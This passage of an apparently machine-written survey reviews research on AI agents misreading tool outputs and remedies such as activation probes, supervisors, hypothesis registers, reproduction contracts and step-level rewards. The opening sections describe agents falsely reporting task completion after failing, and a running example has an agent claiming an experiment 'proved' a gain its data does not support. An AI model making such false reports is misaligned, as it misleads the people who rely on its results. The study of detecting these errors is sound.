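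The probe may also have learned to recognise impossible tasks, which is simpler than recognising dishonest reports. Xu and colleagues produced the failures by giving agents tools that couldn't read or download the required file. The successful runs came from a separate set of tasks with working tools, and false reports occurred only in the first set. A probe that only recognised impossible tasks would therefore classify many runs correctly. With Qwen3-8B, the risk score was already high early in the runs that ended in a false report, and removing the first step from the probe's input lowered its F1 from 0.801 to 0.695. Both results would be expected if the probe partly recognises the task. It can't rely on this alone, though, because some agents in the first set admitted that they had failed.

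Unlike most judges, the probe can run while the agent is still working. MCAIR told the agent to check its progress against the evidence when the risk score passed 0.5, and also before the final report. With a neutral prompt, this reduced Qwen3-8B's false report rate from 73.6% to 16.4%. A prompt with an instruction to be honest lowered the rate to 33.1% without MCAIR and to 9.8% with it.

MCAIR needs access to the model's internal activity, which the companies that make Claude, GPT and Gemini have but users don't. Its probe is also trained to detect false claims of completion. An agent that reads every file and then draws too strong a conclusion from a table has completed its task, so the probe hasn't been trained to flag that error.

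### When to interrupt

An error detected during a run may not need immediate intervention, since the agent might correct it without help. Duan, Jia and colleagues examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents that used websites and desktop programs in *When to Intervene?* (October 2026). The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%) on their own, often within a few steps. In 172 of these cases, they showed no sign of recognising the error and resolved it by carrying on with the task.

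In one run, an agent searching for a flight clicks the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA" there. It notices the problem one step later and soon reopens the airline's page, so interrupting it would have helped little.

The 52% isn't comparable with the lower recovery rate in TRAVERSE, because Duan and colleagues count a recovery once the agent has fixed the error, even if it never solves the task. Recovery ranged from 46% to 66% for the three models that worked on desktop tasks, and was 33% for GPT-5 on web tasks. The web runs came without screenshots, so some recoveries there may have left no evidence.

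Duan and colleagues recommend stepping in mainly when an error is unlikely to resolve itself. Their program, ReCoF, predicts whether an error will do so when it occurs, using the goal and up to five recent steps. Its Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for errors that do and don't resolve themselves, was 9.02% higher than the best existing method's. This gain is relative, so a score of 0.60 would rise to about 0.65.

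Misreadings are probably among the errors that agents are least likely to correct on their own. The agent that typed "SEA" in the wrong place could see the result on the next screen, but a misread table produces no such sign, and the agents in TRAVERSE rarely caught a mistake without one. Waiting for the agent to correct itself can also do more harm than wasting a few steps. The shop's agent misreads the table at step 4 and changes the site at step 6, so a monitor that gives it three steps to reconsider will act too late to prevent the change.

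## What reduces misreading?

Developers can try to prevent misreadings by changing what the tool returns, how the harness handles that output, how the agent records its conclusions, or how the model is trained. Most tests of these remedies measure only whether agents complete more tasks. Only one of the remedies below has a count of misreadings before and after it was applied.

### Putting the answer in the tool's output

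*Aegis* (Song, Su et al., 2025) examined 142 failed runs by three models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3). The agents worked with airline bookings, shop orders, files, customer records and medical records. The researchers identified the first subtask that went wrong in each run and sorted the failures into six categories. In one category, "tool output processing failure", the agent has the right information but compares, calculates, looks up or sorts it incorrectly. For example, one agent collected all the customer service handling times it needed but miscalculated their average. A third of the failures in this category were wrong comparisons.

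When the researchers gave the model only the data for the failed operation, such as the bare list of times, it consistently answered correctly. They conclude that the rest of the prompt had distracted it. This fits Kate and colleagues' finding that models read shortened responses more accurately.

Song and colleagues therefore changed the tools and left the agent unchanged. A product search now also returns the products sorted by price, and a reservation comes with a note on whether the airline's rules allow changes to it. The tool that fetches cases also returns their average handling time, because agents usually calculate it next.

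On the 150 tasks the researchers had used to design these changes, GPT-4.1's tool output processing failures fell from 14 to 6. They fell from five to two in the airline tasks and from five to one in the shop tasks, but did not change in the file and customer-record tasks. In the airline and shop tasks, five runs failed because the agent didn't follow the user's instructions, which had not happened there before. Song and colleagues think the earlier failures had been hiding these.

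Success rates for the three models rose by an average of 6.7% to 12.5%, depending on the type of task. The average gain was 11.8% on the tasks used for the design and 7.0% on held-back tasks. Part of the gain came from changes unrelated to misreading, such as reminding the agent which folder it was in. The method also requires the tool's author to predict which calculation an agent will need. Having the agent parse the output with code, as Kate and colleagues did, removes the need for this prediction, but the agent must then write the right calculation itself.

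### Helpers and supervisors

*FAMA* (April 2026) adds helpers to the harness based on how an agent tends to fail. The agent first attempts a set of tasks, and language models sort its failures into four classes, one of which is wrong retrieval from complex tool outputs. Another model then picks helpers from a fixed list. One helper rewrites tool outputs in a clearer form, another extracts the rules that apply, and a memory module keeps the user's recent requests in view.

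With four open Qwen models, this approach beat a plain ReAct agent by an average of 4.63 percentage points on airline tasks and 5.30 on shop tasks. But the gain probably has little to do with misreading. The most common failures were broken rules and misunderstood context, so the system mostly recommended the memory module and the rule extractor. In a test with Qwen3-14B, three combinations that included the output rewriter all did worse than the recommended set.

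In one example, the agent did misread a tool's output. It tried to send a message to Frank, and the tool returned "sender or receiver does not exist". The agent asked the user to confirm Frank's name, then tried his phone number and email address, but never questioned the sender's name, which was the problem. With a planner and a verifier added, the agent completed the task. But it also entered the sender's name differently from the start, so the planner and verifier may have helped it avoid the error rather than interpret the message correctly.

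Other harnesses check the conclusions directly. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews harnesses for data-analysis agents and divides their work into perception, planning, execution, verification and repair. Two of the systems it describes target unsupported claims. TabClaw checks whether the table supports the conclusions of a finished analysis, and TaPERA bases long answers on program output so that readers can compare each claim with a computed result. The review also notes that information about uncertainty can be lost. For example, a search tool may score a document's relevance, but that score can disappear when the agent summarises the document. The paper is a survey and does not itself measure how well these methods work.

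In *AdaPRA*, Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026) measured how much checking helps. Their agent entered past competitions on Kaggle, in which contestants train a model and submit its predictions. A second agent, the supervisor, reviewed the work every 10 or 20 turns against a list of criteria and could run its own code on the files. In one competition, a wrong file path made all 158,538 test recordings load as silence, so the agent labelled every one "unknown", and no error appeared. The supervisor noticed that the predicted probabilities were identical and traced the problem to the path. This was an error in method rather than a misreading, but a supervisor could check a conclusion against the data in the same way.

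The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-Next and the supervisor on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the average leaderboard percentile of the best of five attempts.

| Setup | Easier competitions | Harder competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 44.5 | 21.3 |
| Harness that keeps the agent's files between attempts | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| The same, with a supervisor that only reads | 63.0 | 31.8 |
| The same, with a supervisor that also runs code | 69.0 | 36.1 |

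Running code helped more than reading alone, but the difference was not statistically significant on the harder competitions. Sonnet 4.6 may also just have given the weaker model good advice.

An agent can ignore a supervisor's report, just as it can ignore any other observation. When the supervisor saved its report to a file, the agent sometimes never opened the file, despite instructions to do so. When the report listed every criterion, most of which had passed, the agent's next action was much the same whether or not one had failed. Naik and colleagues eventually inserted only the failures directly into the conversation.

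### Linking claims to results

Agents in Ríos-García and colleagues' study often gathered a result but did not use it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which makes such gaps visible. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability that it is true, and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. In one run, the agent registered a hypothesis at 0.35, lowered it to 0.16 after a test and marked it as refuted.

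Takahara and Mizoguchi used GPT-5.5 to investigate why certain compounds prefer certain crystal structures in a simulation. They compared three runs that used the protocol with three in which an agent planned its work without it. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief. With the protocol, a belief update followed evidence 78% of the time. This difference is partly built in, because the protocol's tool prompts the agent for a new probability whenever it attaches evidence.

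The protocol records how the agent interprets a result but doesn't correct the interpretation. The agent chooses the new probability and certifies its own evidence, so it can attach a correct table and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported, which could mean the agent guessed well or tested those hypotheses too leniently. Takahara and Mizoguchi didn't measure whether the protocol made conclusions more accurate. They suggest having an independent agent review the evidence.

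The protocol also depends on the model using it. In one of three runs with GPT-4.1, an older model, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached the results to any of them.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, check whether an experiment that ran also followed its design. Their system, ABE-Ralph, reproduces machine-learning papers. It first writes a contract listing the required data, model components, comparisons and measures. If the computer runs out of memory, for instance, the agent is allowed to process fewer images at a time but not to shrink them. Later checks compare the reproduced numbers with the published ones, look for shortcuts in the logic, and test whether the code contains the required components.

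ABE-Ralph scored 58.8 out of 100 on a composite of design, reliability, rigour and completeness, while Claude Code scored 51.0 with equivalent instructions. In a separate test, removing the check on logic lowered the average score by 5.5 points and removing the check on numbers lowered it by 0.7, which suggests that an agent can produce plausible numbers while breaking the design.

Even so, 17 of the 30 reproductions had at least one violation, most often because the agent stopped early. In four, the experiment was too small for the method's advantage to appear, and the result reversed the paper's finding. If an agent concludes from such a run that the method doesn't work, it has misread a correct result. The composite score doesn't count these conclusions separately, so the contract's effect on misreading is unknown.

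### Training on the use of observations

Training could in principle reduce the need for this checking, but most rewards for tool use concern the call itself. *SEARL* (2026) rewards a call that runs and returns valid output. *Agent World Model* (2026) penalises badly formatted calls and otherwise rewards the final outcome. The overview in *MATCH* (2026) covers rewards for choosing the right tool, filling in its arguments correctly and making fewer calls. None of these rewards directly depends on whether the agent understood the output.

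In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter model, to score each step of a data analysis. The model receives the agent's reasoning, code and output, and can run its own code to check them. A sound step scores 1 and a fatal mistake scores 0. A correctable mistake, such as guessing a wrong column name and learning the right one from the error message, scores 0.5, because earlier scoring models penalized this kind of exploration too heavily.

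The researchers then used these scores to train a small Qwen model. The reward for a run is

`r = (1 − β) × outcome + β × (average step score)`

with `β` set to 0.5. Suppose the shop's agent takes three sound steps and then makes its false claim, which the answer key marks as wrong. The outcome is 0 and the average step score is 0.75, so the run earns 0.375. A run with four sound steps and a correct answer earns 1.

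The training can reward a misreading in the last step, because it replaces DataPRM's score for that step with the outcome whenever the two differ. Suppose the answer key marks "the new page raises sales" as correct, perhaps because a larger experiment later confirmed it. DataPRM may give the claim 0 because this table doesn't support it, but the training changes the 0 to 1 and the run earns full marks. The replacement avoids conflicting signals but discards DataPRM's score for the step where an agent usually states its conclusion. Misreadings earlier in the run still lower the reward.

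The trained model scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two tests of data analysis, and did better than a model trained on outcomes alone. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better reading of tool outputs. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also rewarded more than the final answer when they trained a model against tool-induced myopia, but only in mathematics.

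DataPRM was less useful as a live supervisor. When Naik and colleagues replaced their own supervisor with DataPRM, the agent's percentile was lower than with the same harness and no supervisor, at 54.6 versus 60.8 on the easier competitions and 23.1 versus 25.5 on the harder ones. DataPRM evaluates one step at a time, while many of the agent's problems in these competitions, such as settling for the first approach that worked, developed over many steps.

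### Does the harness matter?

These gains don't necessarily contradict Ríos-García and colleagues, who attribute 1.5% of the explained variance in success to the harness. The studies changed different things and measured the effects differently.

| Study | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Three very different models, two similar harnesses | Harness: 1.5% of explained variance |
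| Song and colleagues | What the tools return | Success up 6.7% to 12.5% |
| *FAMA* | Helpers added to the prompt | 4.63 and 5.30 points above ReAct |
| Naik and colleagues | Saved files, tools and a second model | 24.5 and 14.8 percentile points |
| Takahara and Mizoguchi | A register of hypotheses | More recorded belief updates, accuracy not measured |
| Yu and colleagues | A contract and checks | Composite score of 58.8, against 51.0 for Claude Code |

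A harness can account for a small share of the variance in success rates and still make a large difference. Suppose a weak model succeeds on 20% of tasks with an old harness and 30% with a new one, while a strong model succeeds on 70% and 80%. The new harness adds 10 points for both models, but the models differ by 50 points. The variance due to the model is therefore (50/2)² = 625, and the variance due to the harness is (10/2)² = 25. The harness accounts for 25 out of 650, or less than 4%. If the models had differed by only 4 points, the same 10-point gain would have accounted for 86% of the variance.

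Ríos-García and colleagues also varied how much detail the tools returned, which explained just 0.1% of the variance. This doesn't conflict with Song and colleagues' results either, because a longer description of the same data differs from a finished calculation.

The gains show that a harness can raise success, but they are much weaker evidence that it changes how a model reasons about what it sees, which is Ríos-García and colleagues' main concern. Naik and colleagues' harness also raised the share of easier competitions with a valid entry from 76.3% to 100%, so part of its gain came from agents that had previously failed to submit one. Song and colleagues reduced misreading mostly by giving the model less to work out. That is a good solution for someone running a shop, but it won't help with a question the tool's developer didn't expect.

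### The checkout experiment again

Suppose the shop's agent has again printed the correct table and is about to write that the experiment proved the new page raises sales.

Following Song and colleagues, the shop could have the tool make the comparison and print the verdict:

```
p-value (two-sided)     0.197    not significant at 0.05
95% interval            -0.009 to 0.045    a loss or a gain is possible
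```

This would probably stop the false claim, because the agent only has to repeat what it reads. Without the second line, an agent might see only "not significant" and report that the page makes no difference. Parsing the output with code wouldn't help, because the agent has no trouble finding the numbers.

The helpers that *FAMA* recommended most often wouldn't help either, because the agent hasn't forgotten the user's request, and it has broken a rule only if someone has written one about statistical evidence. A supervisor like Naik and colleagues' would recompute the p-value, get 0.197 and confirm that the table is right. It would object to the claim only if one of its criteria covered the strength of conclusions. Using a detector such as Scout to choose among several runs could work if the agent had read the table correctly in at least one of them.

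The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol might even allow the agent to mark a version of the claim as supported. If the agent starts with no preference between a gain and a loss and treats all sizes of effect as equally plausible, a difference of 1.29 standard errors gives a probability of about 0.90 that the new page is better, which is above the protocol's threshold of 0.8. If it instead starts with an even chance that the page makes no difference, and otherwise expects an effect of around two percentage points in either direction, the same table raises its belief in a gain from 0.25 to only about 0.43. In both cases, the register would show that the agent was far from certain, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from writing "proved" in the report.

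Training with step rewards might make the claim less likely, but nobody has measured this.

A contract like ABE-Ralph's would catch the earlier method error, in which the code counted 8,000 page views as visitors, because it would specify 2,000 visitors. It would stop the false claim only if it also stated what counts as proof. If the shop requires a p-value below 0.05 before the agent can switch customers to the new page, a one-line comparison in the harness blocks the switch at step 6, even if the agent has already written the false claim at step 4.
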